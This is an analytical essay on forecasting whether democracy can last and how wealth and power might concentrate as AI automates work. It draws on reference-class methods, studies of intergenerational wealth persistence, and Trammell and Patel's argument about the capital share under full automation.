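The rule also rests on the strong assumption that a trend's yearly chance of ending is one divided by its age, so a trend becomes safer as it gets older. For democracy, the risk would be 1 in 200 a year now and 1 in 400 a year two centuries from now. If the risk stayed at 1 in 200, democracy's chance of lasting another thousand years would be about 0.7%, rather than the 17% the rule gives. Caves gives the example of an excited atom, whose chance of decaying in the next minute stays the same however long it has survived, while for people the risk of dying rises with age.

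Democracy could fit any of these patterns. One reader of Garfinkel's post noted that established democracies are fairly resilient to coups, which suggests the risk is falling. But Garfinkel's argument about automation suggests it will rise.

Caves concludes that we should use Gott's rule only when the thing in question has no identifiable time scales. If Garfinkel is right about automation, democracy has one, which is the time until machines can do all human work. Garfinkel cites a survey in which the average AI researcher expected this within a century and a half. Gott's rule also assumes that nothing is special about the moment of observation, which looks doubtful here. Gott happened to be in Berlin on a tour of Europe, whereas Garfinkel is asking about democracy partly because he thinks automation may soon threaten it.

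Even a little knowledge of the case can improve on the rule. In 1996 Gott applied it to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917. His rule gave them about a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves calculates a 26% chance, assuming that each of the thirty major-league teams was equally likely to win every year. The White Sox won in 2005. One win can't show which figure was better, but Caves's figure at least accounts for the number of teams competing.

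Caves starts with how long similar things have lasted, discards those that ended before reaching the current age of the thing being forecast, and looks at how long the rest lasted. Suppose historians had recorded 100 political and social trends. Sixty ended within 200 years, thirty ended after between 200 and 1,200 years, and ten lasted longer. Democracy has already outlasted the sixty, so the chance that it will last another thousand years is 10 out of the remaining 40, or 25%.

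Readers of Garfinkel's post proposed building a database of this kind. One warned that historians of older periods might record fewer short-lived trends. Omitting trends that ended within 200 years would not affect this calculation, which discards them. But if historians had overlooked half of the thirty that ended later, the remaining record would give 10 out of 25, or 40%, which is too optimistic.

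### Early democracy

The figure of 4% depends on what counts as democracy. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), David Stasavage, a political scientist at New York University, uses a broad definition, which a Cato Institute review summarises as a system in which rulers must seek consent from the governed through a council or assembly. He describes democratic practices in ancient Mesopotamia, precolonial Africa and the Americas before European conquest, and his examples of what he calls early democracy include the Huron people of North America. In an interview for Democracy Paradox, *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), he says that early democracy emerged independently in so many places that it seems to be "something that occurs naturally".

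In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) propose that rulers shared power to learn how much they could tax. A ruler without a bureaucracy doesn't know how much his subjects produce, and giving them a role in government is one way to find out. The theory predicts more councils where harvests are harder to predict. Ahmed and Stasavage tested this with the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a collection of societies that anthropologists use for comparisons. According to Visnjic (2020), in *Review of The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, places with more variable yields were significantly more likely to have councils. This is a correlation, but it supports a specific theory about when rulers share power.

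If we count every society with a council, democracy was common long before 1800 and 4% is far too low. Garfinkel cites Stasavage's book in his endnotes and replies that early democracies usually gave elites much more say than common people, and that they mostly arose where states were small and weak. So Stasavage's evidence weakens the claim that people have nearly always lived under unchecked rulers, but it gives less support to the idea that large, powerful states can remain democratic for a thousand years.

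Stasavage's explanation of the decline is also a reason for concern. He argues that early democracy died out as societies grew, rulers found new ways to monitor production, and people found it harder to move away. A government that can use AI to monitor its economy has even less need to ask a council what people produce. This does not settle whether such a government could make its rule permanent.

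Another reader went back further, to the time before states. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that people lived in fairly equal groups and made decisions together until about 12,000 years ago. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, states account for only 2.5% of that time, and dictatorship becomes the exception. Boehm's view is disputed. A different reader pointed to evidence from 34 regions that many peoples without agriculture lived in larger and more unequal groups than researchers had assumed.

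We could also narrow the class to industrial states, where democracy has been far more common. Then the record is only about two centuries long, and it includes no fully automated economy.

Political scientists often study a different class, existing democracies, and ask how many break down. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, Treisman concludes from historical data that fear of a global slide into autocracy is premature. *Why Democracies Survive*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, reports that democracies that have begun to backslide have more often survived than broken down. But the article attributes their survival partly to economic conditions, which Garfinkel expects automation to change. He thinks this research is more useful for forecasting individual countries or the next few decades than the whole world over centuries.

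### Causes against counts

Several readers objected that we know too much about why democracy spread to rely on any of these counts. This objection has force. Nobody would estimate the fifty-year-old woman's remaining life from her age alone, because we understand ageing and have good records of when people die. If we understood democracy equally well, Gott's rule would be useless and the 4% figure nearly useless.

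But the proposed causes of democracy lead to different forecasts. One reader argued that democracies spread because they were better at war, since they could borrow more easily and their leaders suffered worse consequences for defeat. If so, the future of democracy depends on whether it will still bring a military advantage. Another reader suggested that large societies need democracy to process information, so it may survive unless a central authority with better machines can process that information instead. Garfinkel also mentions a theory by the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels, in which newly rich people support democracy to protect their wealth from rulers. That motive could survive automation if some rich people remain outside the government.

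Garfinkel warns against trusting any of these theories too much, since they are hard to confirm. Industrialisation, for example, doesn't explain why India is a long-standing democracy and China a dictatorship. A forecaster who relies on causes therefore has to choose among theories, much as a forecaster who relies on counts has to choose among classes. (Some methods avoid choosing one theory by giving weight to several.)

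Knowing the causes of an outcome can still help us choose a reference class. If ordinary people's bargaining power explains democracy, we should look at societies whose rulers did not depend on them for work or soldiers. If rulers' need for information explains it, we should look at what happened when rulers acquired better records. Ancient China, which Stasavage uses to explain the rise of autocracy, is then a more useful comparison than the average of all states.

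### Naming the method

Garfinkel calls his count of years "an outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo lists the looser uses of that phrase, including extending a trend, averaging the results of different methods, deferring to experts, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He also lists what people call the inside view, and one well-known model of AI timelines appears on both lists. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" now involve a reference class.

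Kokotajlo worries that people trust other methods because reference class forecasting has a good reputation. Research on forecasting supports using past frequencies, but that doesn't make it reliable to reject a prediction because it seems too weird. He recommends that people name the method they used instead of saying "outside view" or "inside view". He also wants to reserve "reference class" for a large set of closely similar cases and to call looser comparisons analogies.

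By that standard, much of the evidence about democracy is weaker than it looks. The 4% figure is a real frequency, but it comes from one continuous history in which states conquered and copied one another, so fifty centuries are far from fifty independent cases. The comparison with witch-hunting is an analogy. Gott's rule uses only the age of the trend itself, not other past cases.

Some readers of Kokotajlo's post thought he had gone too far. One argued that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and that it is enough to ask a forecaster what she means by "outside view". Another saw a useful distinction between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Both were defending the terms. Kokotajlo does not object to base rates themselves and writes that he loves reference classes.

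The strongest argument for base rates is that they keep forecasters from overreacting to recent events. Garfinkel collects predictions about democracy from the past two centuries, and they vary with the politics of the time. In the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville thought that the progress of equality resembled a divine decree. In 1984 the French writer Jean-François Revel feared that democracy was "a brief parenthesis" about to close. Within a decade, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe. By 2020 the historian Anne Applebaum was wondering whether democracy was already in its twilight. All three could cite plausible causes, but the long historical record of states hardly changed between their predictions.

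That steadiness would have misled forecasters in 1800. Dictatorship had been the normal form of government for about 4,800 years, so Gott's rule would have given it a 96% chance of remaining so for another two centuries.

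## How much present wealth and power predict

A forecaster who distrusts long counts of past cases can start from who is rich and powerful now. She then needs to know how large their advantage is and how much of it lasts from one generation to the next.

### Wealth and power in 2026

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households held 32.5% of household wealth, as Beren reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). That is the highest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989. The table's last column divides each group's share of wealth by its share of households.

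| US households | Share of wealth | Average wealth as a multiple of the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 15% | 150 |
| Rest of the top 1% | 17.5% | 19 |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 4 |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 0.7 |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 0.05 |

An average household in the top 0.1% is worth about $204 million, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). More than half of that group's assets are stocks and mutual funds, and AI and technology companies have driven much of the stock market's rise.

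Wealth is even more concentrated in the world as a whole. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* estimates that the richest 10% of people own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorest half own 2%. The richest 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own over 6%, up from almost 4% in 1995.

The ten largest fortunes came to $2.8 trillion on 1 December 2026, according to Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026), which uses Forbes figures. All ten belonged to American men. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had $890 billion, more than twice as much as Jeff Bezos in second place. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion a year, so Musk's fortune equals nearly 3% of it, about double the 1.5% usually cited for Rockefeller's.

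It is less clear who owns AI. Several of the ten hold large stakes in companies that build it, including Musk and Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The richest 1% of American households own about 51% of the country's stocks and funds. But the economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that the Fed's data can't show who holds the AI stocks, because they are based on the assumption that every group owns the same mix of stocks.

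Owning a company is also different from controlling it. Mark Zuckerberg has only about 13% of Meta's shares, but they carry a majority of the votes. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation took about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint the whole board.

AI companies also need computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of this capacity goes to customers other than the leading AI developers, so the companies that own the chips and those that build the best models only partly overlap.

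80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. The first figure must exclude India, which has more than 1.4 billion people and which V-Dem, a research institute that rates political regimes, classes as an electoral autocracy. Counting India as a democracy would raise the share of people living in democracies from over a quarter to nearly half.

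Only the election figures measure political control directly. The household and fortune figures measure wealth, and the chip figures measure productive capacity, which a government can tax, regulate or seize. Economic power is less concentrated among countries and companies than the fortunes might suggest. 80,000 Hours, which considers extreme concentration of power through AI one of the world's most pressing problems, points out that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company as much as 1%.

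### Krugman's argument

Krugman thinks that if AI had arrived in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when wealth and income were unusually equal, steeply progressive taxes and strong regulation would very likely have contained its destructive effects. AI is instead arriving in a country where a handful of billionaires have enormous wealth and political influence. Concentrated wealth leads to low taxes on capital, weak protection for workers and little action against monopolies, and those policies concentrate wealth further. He concludes that AI will probably do more harm than it would in a more equal country, unless its effects provoke a revolt against the oligarchy.

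*The New Inequality*, an earlier essay by Krugman (2026), explains why AI could make this worse. Higher pay for educated workers accounts for some of the rise in inequality between about 1980 and 2000. Since then, he writes, more of the economy's rewards have gone to a small group that lives off its assets. A technology that raises profits would therefore help people who are already very wealthy.

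Krugman also says that wealth at the top is far more concentrated now than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, which is doubtful for the top 1% as a whole. The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* cites Piketty's estimate that the top 1% held nearly half of American wealth in 1928 and 1929, compared with a third today. Piketty's methods differ from the Fed's, but probably not by enough to close that gap. Krugman's claim fits the largest fortunes better, as the comparison between Musk and Rockefeller suggests.

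America in the 1950s had more equal wealth, higher taxes, stronger unions and stricter regulation, so the thought experiment doesn't show which of these would have protected people. If taxes and regulation would have protected them, a country could adopt those without first reducing its billionaires' fortunes. The sociologist Lane Kenworthy takes a similar view of inequality in general. In The Straits Times' *Rich Americans had a good 2025. Everyone else fell behind*, he argues that we are likely to make more progress on living standards and democracy by pursuing them directly than by reducing inequality and hoping they follow.

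The mechanical cotton picker complicates the comparison further. Machines picked only a small part of the American cotton crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by the end of the 1960s. The sharecroppers and labourers they replaced were often Black southerners whom local officials kept from voting, and the strong unions and steep taxes of the time did little to help them. This supports Krugman's point that a technology does more harm to people without power. But national wealth shares, which were then close to their most equal, did not show who would be hurt.

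Krugman could reply to Kenworthy that the rich keep the government from adopting protective policies. Krugman's argument therefore depends on how reliably wealth turns into political power.

### From wealth to political power

Wealth buys access to politicians. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman describe an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were campaign donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials were more than three times as likely to meet attendees described as donors. Most political donations in France and South Korea come from the richest 10% of citizens, according to the World Inequality Lab.

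In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence over policy rather than access to meetings. They collected 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each change. Once they accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, the preferences of average citizens had almost no separate effect.

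That is weaker evidence of oligarchy than it seems, because the two groups usually wanted the same thing. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, reanalyzed the same data and found that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about nine out of ten proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Both studies count people at the 90th percentile of income as affluent, so neither can measure the influence of billionaires.

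Our evidence on billionaires comes from individual cases, and it is mixed. Gioino (2026), in *AI will make the 'tech bro' class even richer*, reports that Trump indefinitely postponed an executive order on AI in May 2026 after Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks campaigned against it. We don't know what Trump would have done without their campaign. Musk also ran DOGE, a Trump administration cost-cutting project, and Krugman writes that Musk used the position to cut off aid to poor countries. Yet Michael Bloomberg spent about a billion dollars of his own money on the 2020 Democratic primaries and won only American Samoa. In 2025 Musk and groups he funded spent over $20 million on a Wisconsin supreme court election, and their candidate lost by about ten points.

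These cases suggest that money is more useful for influencing an official's decision than for winning a contested election. That is still worrying, because much of AI policy consists of decisions that few voters follow. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in his interview with Gioino that economic inequality can turn into political inequality. He pointed out that the technology leaders who promote AI also want a smaller government, which would be less able to help displaced workers.

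Voters have curbed large fortunes before. The economist Emmanuel Saez says in The Straits Times that American democracy overcame the first Gilded Age through monopoly regulation and progressive taxes. In an email quoted by The Spokesman-Review, Piketty wrote that the rich can accumulate a lot if they capture the state, but that "history suggests that politics can revert quite quickly". By mid-2026, lawmakers in at least a dozen states had proposed new taxes on the wealthiest, and campaigners in California said they had enough signatures for a vote on a one-time tax on billionaires. But the rich can limit a tax by moving away. At least twelve billionaires left California that year, although the state gained 23 new ones.

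Outside democracies, rulers often decide who stays rich. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man when the police arrested him in 2003, and the state then broke up his oil company. In countries without free elections, where billions of people live, a list of billionaires may be a poor guide to who holds power.

Wealth gives its owners influence, but the limits of that influence vary with the decision and the country. Krugman's argument looks fairly strong for the next decade or two, when most of today's rich will still be alive and the same tax and competition laws may still apply. After that, its strength depends on how quickly their advantages fade.

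### How quickly an advantage fades

Let r be the fraction of a family's advantage that one generation passes on to the next, on average. If r is 0.5 and the parents are 40% richer than average, their children will be about 20% richer and their grandchildren about 10% richer. After h generations:

expected gap from the average = today's gap × r^h

The formula describes an average over many families. Some heirs will do much better and others will lose everything, but if their luck averages out, the expected gap shrinks by the same factor each generation. With 30-year generations, the fraction of today's gap that remains is as follows.

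| Generations | Years | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 120 | 6% | 32% | 66% | 96% |
| 10 | 300 | 0.1% | 6% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 600 | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 12% | 82% |

In the far future, r matters much more than the size of today's gap. Economists usually measure wealth gaps in logarithms, so r applies to ratios. If a family has 1,000 times the average wealth and r = 0.5, its children will typically have the square root of that, about 32 times the average. After four generations, its descendants will have about 1.5 times the average. Starting with a million times the average would raise that only to 2.4 times. If the family starts with 1,000 times the average but r is 0.75, its descendants will have nearly nine times the average after four generations, and if r is 0.99, more than 700 times.

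Learning that a fortune is a thousand times larger than previously thought should therefore change a forecast for the 22nd century less than learning that r is 0.75 rather than 0.5, although newspapers report the size of fortunes every day and almost never report r.

The table also treats r as constant. Estimates of r come from societies with inheritance taxes, wars, divorces and incompetent heirs, and a change in any of these could change r. (The reasons why advanced AI might push it close to 1 concern political control as much as wealth, and they need separate treatment.)

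### Florentine taxpayers and English surnames

Studies that compare parents with their children usually find that advantages fade quickly. In *The Correlation of Wealth across Generations* (2003), Kerwin Charles and Erik Hurst estimated the correlation (r) between American parents' and children's wealth at 0.37, measured before the parents had died and left bequests. At that rate, about 2% of an advantage would remain after four generations.

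Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti tested persistence over a much longer period in *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (2021). They compared the average earnings and wealth of surnames in Florence's 1427 tax census with those of people in the city who had the same surnames in 2011. They found that about 4% of the original earnings gap between surnames remained after nearly six centuries. People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than people whose surname was at the 10th percentile. For property wealth, the difference was more than 10%.

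If r were 0.5, only about a millionth of an advantage would remain after that long, too little for any statistical method to detect. If 4% remains after about 19 generations of 30 years, r is roughly 0.85. The study therefore shows much more persistence than comparisons of parents and children suggest. But a 5% difference in earnings is small, and parents' jobs are a much better guide to a child's prospects today than the family's ancestors in the fifteenth century.

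Both conclusions depend on surnames being a good substitute for family trees. Some modern Florentines share a surname with a rich taxpayer of 1427 without descending from him, which would make the true persistence higher than 4%. Families that died out or left the city are missing, and we don't know whether they were rising or falling.

Gregory Clark argues that persistence (r) is high almost everywhere. In *The Son Also Rises* (2014), he followed rare surnames through records of universities, professions and wealth at death in countries including England, Sweden, the United States, India and China. He usually found persistence of about 0.7 to 0.9, even in Sweden, which has a reputation for high mobility.

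Clark explains the conflict with other studies by distinguishing a family's underlying status from its measured wealth or income. A talented and well-connected lawyer who takes a badly paid job looks poor in the data, but her children inherit her talents and connections. Suppose two-thirds of the variation in measured wealth reflects underlying status, the rest is luck, and the correlation between parents' and children's status is 0.75. The correlation between their measured wealth will then be ⅔ × 0.75 = 0.5. After four generations it will be ⅔ × 0.75^4, or about 0.21, whereas applying the simple formula to the measured 0.5 would predict 0.5^4, or about 0.06.

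If Clark is right, grandparents' status should predict wealth better than the simple formula implies. *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility and the Role of Inheritance* (2018), by Adrian Adermon, Mikael Lindahl and Daniel Waldenström, uses records of several generations of families from Malmö, Sweden. The correlation in wealth rank was 0.3 to 0.4 between parents and children, and 0.1 to 0.2 between grandparents and grandchildren. The simple formula predicts 0.09 to 0.16 for grandparents. Clark's version, with r at 0.75, predicts 0.23 to 0.3, which is higher than the correlation found in these families.

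Other critics object to using surnames. *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data* (2018), by Florencia Torche and Alejandro Corvalan, shows that averaging by surname measures the persistence of differences between groups, which can be much greater than that of differences between individuals. People with a rare surname may share an ethnicity, a religion or a region, and discrimination against the group can last for centuries even if families within it rise and fall.

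This criticism weakens Clark's claim that one high rate describes all families, but his estimates can still inform long-run forecasts, which are often about groups. For example, whether the descendants of today's shareholders will be richer than everyone else's in 2150 depends on the persistence of a group average. Most of this evidence implies an r between 0.4 and 0.85, which would leave anywhere from under 3% to over 50% of an advantage after four generations.

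### Rich people who change places

The names on lists of the very richest people change a great deal over time. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (2015), by Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu, compared the first Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, from 1982, with the 2014 list and found that only 34 of the original names remained. This exaggerates how quickly families lost their money, because many people on the first list had died by 2014, and a fortune divided among several children may leave each of them with too little to make the list.

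Fortunes that depend on one company's shares can change within months. International Business Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026) reports that Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, lost about $115 billion, or 40% of his fortune, in a year. Elon Musk had $891 billion on 12 November 2026 and $813 billion on 25 November. By 3 December he was back above $900 billion, according to TASS's *Musk's wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, fell out of the Forbes top ten during the same month. Some fortunes last into the next generation. Five heirs of Sam Walton control nearly 45% of Walmart more than thirty years after his death.

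But turnover among the rich is compatible with permanent inequality. Suppose one of ten families owns 55% of all wealth, the other nine own 5% each, and a lottery decides every generation which family gets the large share. Today's richest family has a one in ten chance of winning again, so its expected share next generation is 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%, which is the average. Here r is zero, yet whichever family is richest owns 55% in every generation.

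We therefore can't infer from a low r for families how unequal a society will be. New fortunes can even increase inequality. In *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (2023), Matthieu Gomez separated the growth of existing American fortunes from the arrival of new ones that pushed others off the Forbes list. The new fortunes accounted for more than half of the rise in top wealth shares since 1985. We can't use the Fed's figures to check this for the wider population, because they cover whoever is in the top 0.1% in a given quarter and don't follow the same households.

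Which kind of persistence matters depends on the forecast. To predict whether the Musk or Walton families will be rich in 2150, we need to know how strongly wealth persists within families (r). A forecast of whether most people will own little compared with a few depends instead on how long the top share of wealth stays high, largely regardless of who holds it. The American top share, for example, fell from nearly half in the late 1920s to 22.5% in 1990, then rose to 32.5% today.

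Turnover among billionaires only partly eases the concern about Krugman's feedback loop. Low taxes can outlast every individual fortune if each new set of billionaires lobbies for them. Turnover would help more if rising billionaires had reasons to oppose the established ones, for example by supporting antitrust action against them.

### Countries since 1500

Researchers who study countries disagree even more sharply about persistence. In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong recorded which technologies people used in the territories of today's countries in 1000 BC, at the start of the Christian era and in 1500. The technologies for 1500 included firearms, printing and ocean-going ships. Places that had more of them in 1500 tend to be richer today. Comin, Easterly and Gong suggest that each technology makes the next easier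 to adopt, so an early lead persists.

*Reversal of Fortune* (2002), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, reports that among former European colonies, places that were richer in 1500 tend to be poorer today. Few reliable income figures exist for 1500, so they used population density and the share of people living in towns as measures of prosperity. The Mughal, Aztec and Inca empires were much more urban than the lands that became the United States, Canada and Australia, and their territories are now much poorer. Across former colonies, an urban share ten percentage points lower in 1500 goes with roughly twice the income today.

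Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson attribute the reversal in relative wealth among colonised places to institutions. In rich and populous places, Europeans took over or created systems for extracting taxes and forced labour. In emptier places, they settled in large numbers and set up institutions that protected the property of a broad group of settlers. Most of the reversal happened in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when these institutions let the settler colonies take advantage of industrialisation.

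Much of the conflict between the studies comes from whether they track territories or people and their descendants. In 1500, the people living in what is now Australia had few of the era's technologies, but most Australians today descend from people who lived elsewhere. Comin, Easterly and Gong find that technology in 1500 is more strongly linked to present income when they match each country with the places where its population's ancestors lived. Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman applied the same idea to former colonies in *Persistence of Fortune* (2014) and found that prosperity reversed for territories but persisted for people and their descendants.

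This doesn't refute the explanation based on institutions, because the settlers could have brought their institutions as well as their skills. But it does mean that a forecaster has to decide whose advantage she is predicting. The Inca and Aztec elites lost their position even though, statistically, technology in 1500 predicted the future quite well.

The timing of the reversal is also a reason not to treat r as constant. A forecaster in 1700 who estimated persistence from the previous two centuries would have seen little sign that the sparsely settled colonies of North America would overtake Mexico and India. The ranking changed when a new technology gave an advantage to places with different institutions.

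### Why a recent run of growth is a weak guide

High wealth tends to last longer than fast growth. Most countries that were rich in 1990 are still rich, but the countries that were growing fastest then are often not the ones growing fastest today.

Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers wrote *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014) in response to forecasts that China and India would keep growing rapidly for decades. They found that a country's growth in one decade is only weakly related to its growth in the next. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (1993), which they wrote with William Easterly and Michael Kremer, put the correlation between decades at 0.1 to 0.3. Pritchett and Summers also found that periods of growth above 6% a year typically lasted about nine years, and that growth afterwards usually fell close to the world average of about 2%.

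Suppose a country has grown by 8% a year for a decade, the average is 2%, and a quarter of the gap carries over from each decade to the next. Its expected growth is 2% + 0.25 × 6% = 3.5% a year in the next decade and about 2.4% in the one after. At those rates, its economy would grow by a factor of 1.8 over the twenty years. Extending the 8% rate would give a factor of 4.7.

China shows both the value and the limits of the method. It had already grown extremely fast for more than thirty years when Pritchett and Summers wrote, far longer than the usual nine. Its official growth rate has since fallen to about 5%, well below its earlier pace but still above the world average.

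Companies follow a similar pattern. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Louis Chan, Jason Karceski and Josef Lakonishok found that American firms with fast earnings growth sustained it over the long term hardly more often than expected by chance. This finding is more relevant to AI companies than the record of countries is, and it gives a reason to doubt forecasts that extend those companies' recent growth.

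The same caution applies to the rise in top wealth shares. The Federal Reserve series *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, published on FRED, puts the American share at 30.8% in early 2025, which means it rose by 1.7 percentage points in the five quarters to mid-2026. At that rate the top 1% would hold half of the country's wealth in about thirteen years, but at the average rate since 1990 it would take more than sixty. Zwick, in his comments to Osmonbekov, thinks the recent gap between the very richest and the rest of the 1% looks more like the result of specific economic shocks than of deep structural change.

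Extrapolating current growth in AI computing soon gives an impossible result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share of the total would double every two and a half years. Starting from a tenth, OpenAI would be using all the world's AI chips after eight years, so at least one of the rates has to change before then.

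## Whether full automation would break the economic pattern

The evidence on how quickly fortunes and growth rates fade comes from economies in which most people work for a living. If machines could do all the work, that might be a structural break, meaning a change in the process that produced the past data, after which old patterns no longer predict what happens.

Economic patterns have broken before. Someone who extrapolated from the flat record of English wages in 1790 would have predicted no progress in the nineteenth century. But an unusual stretch of data doesn't always mean that the underlying process has changed. Allen's model uses the same equations to produce both Engels' pause, when British wages stagnated while output per worker grew, and the rise in wages that followed. We therefore need to ask which process produced the past pattern, and whether full automation would change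 that process.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would break the economic pattern. They think Piketty's theory of how wealth concentrates was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital raised wages and reduced the return to its owners, but will probably be right once capital can produce without workers. They don't say when that will be.

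### What happens when capital grows tenfold

Capital means everything productive besides labour, such as a barber's chair or a factory's equipment. The effect of having more of it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when wages rise. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is 0.5. Economists often assume that σ is constant, which gives this production function:

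Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number that sets how much capital matters. If firms pay for each input according to what one more unit of it adds to output, then:

capital share ÷ labour share = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and capital and labour are gross complements, so accumulating capital lowers the capital share. When σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and accumulating capital raises the capital share.

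Suppose the capital share starts at one third, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 1/2. Capital then grows tenfold while labour stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the ratio falls to 1/20, which makes the capital share 1/21, or about 5%. If σ is 2, then ρ is 1/2 and the ratio rises to 1/2 × √10, or 1.58, which makes the capital share about 61%.

| σ | Capital share | Output | Wages | Return on each unit of capital |
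|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | ×1.4 | ×2.0 | ×0.02 |
| 1 | 33% | ×2.2 | ×2.2 | ×0.22 |
| 2 | 61% | ×3.0 | ×1.7 | ×0.54 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 83% | ×4.0 | ×1.0 | ×1.0 |

In the first row, owners have ten times as much capital, but their total income falls by about four-fifths. Trammell and Patel compare this to hammers, which lose their value when there aren't enough hands to use them. In the third row, owners' total income rises more than fivefold. Wages still rise by about 70%, so workers become richer even though their share of income falls from 67% to 39%. Wages stay the same only if capital and labor are perfect substitutes.

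### The evidence that capital needed workers

The capital share in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40% while capital per worker grew enormously, which may seem odd if capital and labour are complements. The usual explanation is that new technology mostly saves labour, so one worker can now do what several used to do. If capital per worker grows tenfold and technology also makes each worker ten times as effective, the ratio of capital to effective labour doesn't change. The capital share then stays at, say, a third, and wages rise tenfold.

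A constant share is weak evidence on its own, because an elasticity of exactly 1 would also produce it. Direct estimates of the elasticity are better evidence. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019) of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The finding that capital does not easily replace labour is very robust, at least for the United States, and studies of individual firms and industries support it. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares, as expected from the first row of the table.

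The direction of invention also suggests that labour was the bottleneck. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, but inventors have concentrated on saving labour. And if capital could already have multiplied without more workers, each improvement in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

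Piketty's main evidence to the contrary is that capital and its share of income were both low in mid-twentieth-century Britain and France. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily then. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and changing prices.

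The case against Piketty on the past therefore looks strong, although the 2,419 estimates come from only 77 studies and so amount to far fewer independent tests. But every estimate comes from a period when machines needed people to design, run and repair them. The stronger this evidence is, the larger the break from the past would be if σ rose above 1, but we can't tell from it whether that will happen.

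### Whether the capital share would approach 1

Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, even for high wages, but nothing important would depend on their work. Capital and labour would then be gross substitutes, and accumulating more capital would push capital's share of income towards 1.

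The capital share could take a long time to approach 100%. If labour is fixed and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 2, the share reaches 94% after capital has grown a thousandfold. If σ is 1.2, it reaches 61% after the same growth and 83% after capital has grown a millionfold.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise the capital share but objects that Trammell and Patel jump from a rising share to a share of 100%. He argues that the share can approach 100% only if people have no comparative advantage in anything or capital keeps growing without limit. Capital grows only while its return covers depreciation plus the 3–5% a year that he thinks savers want for waiting to spend.

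Suppose, with invented numbers, that σ rises to 2 when capital earns 12% a year before depreciation and receives one third of income. The production function then implies that the return falls towards 4% as capital accumulates. If equipment loses 5% of its value every year and savers want 3% after depreciation, they stop adding capital when the return before depreciation reaches 8%. By then capital has quadrupled, and its share of income has settled at 50%.

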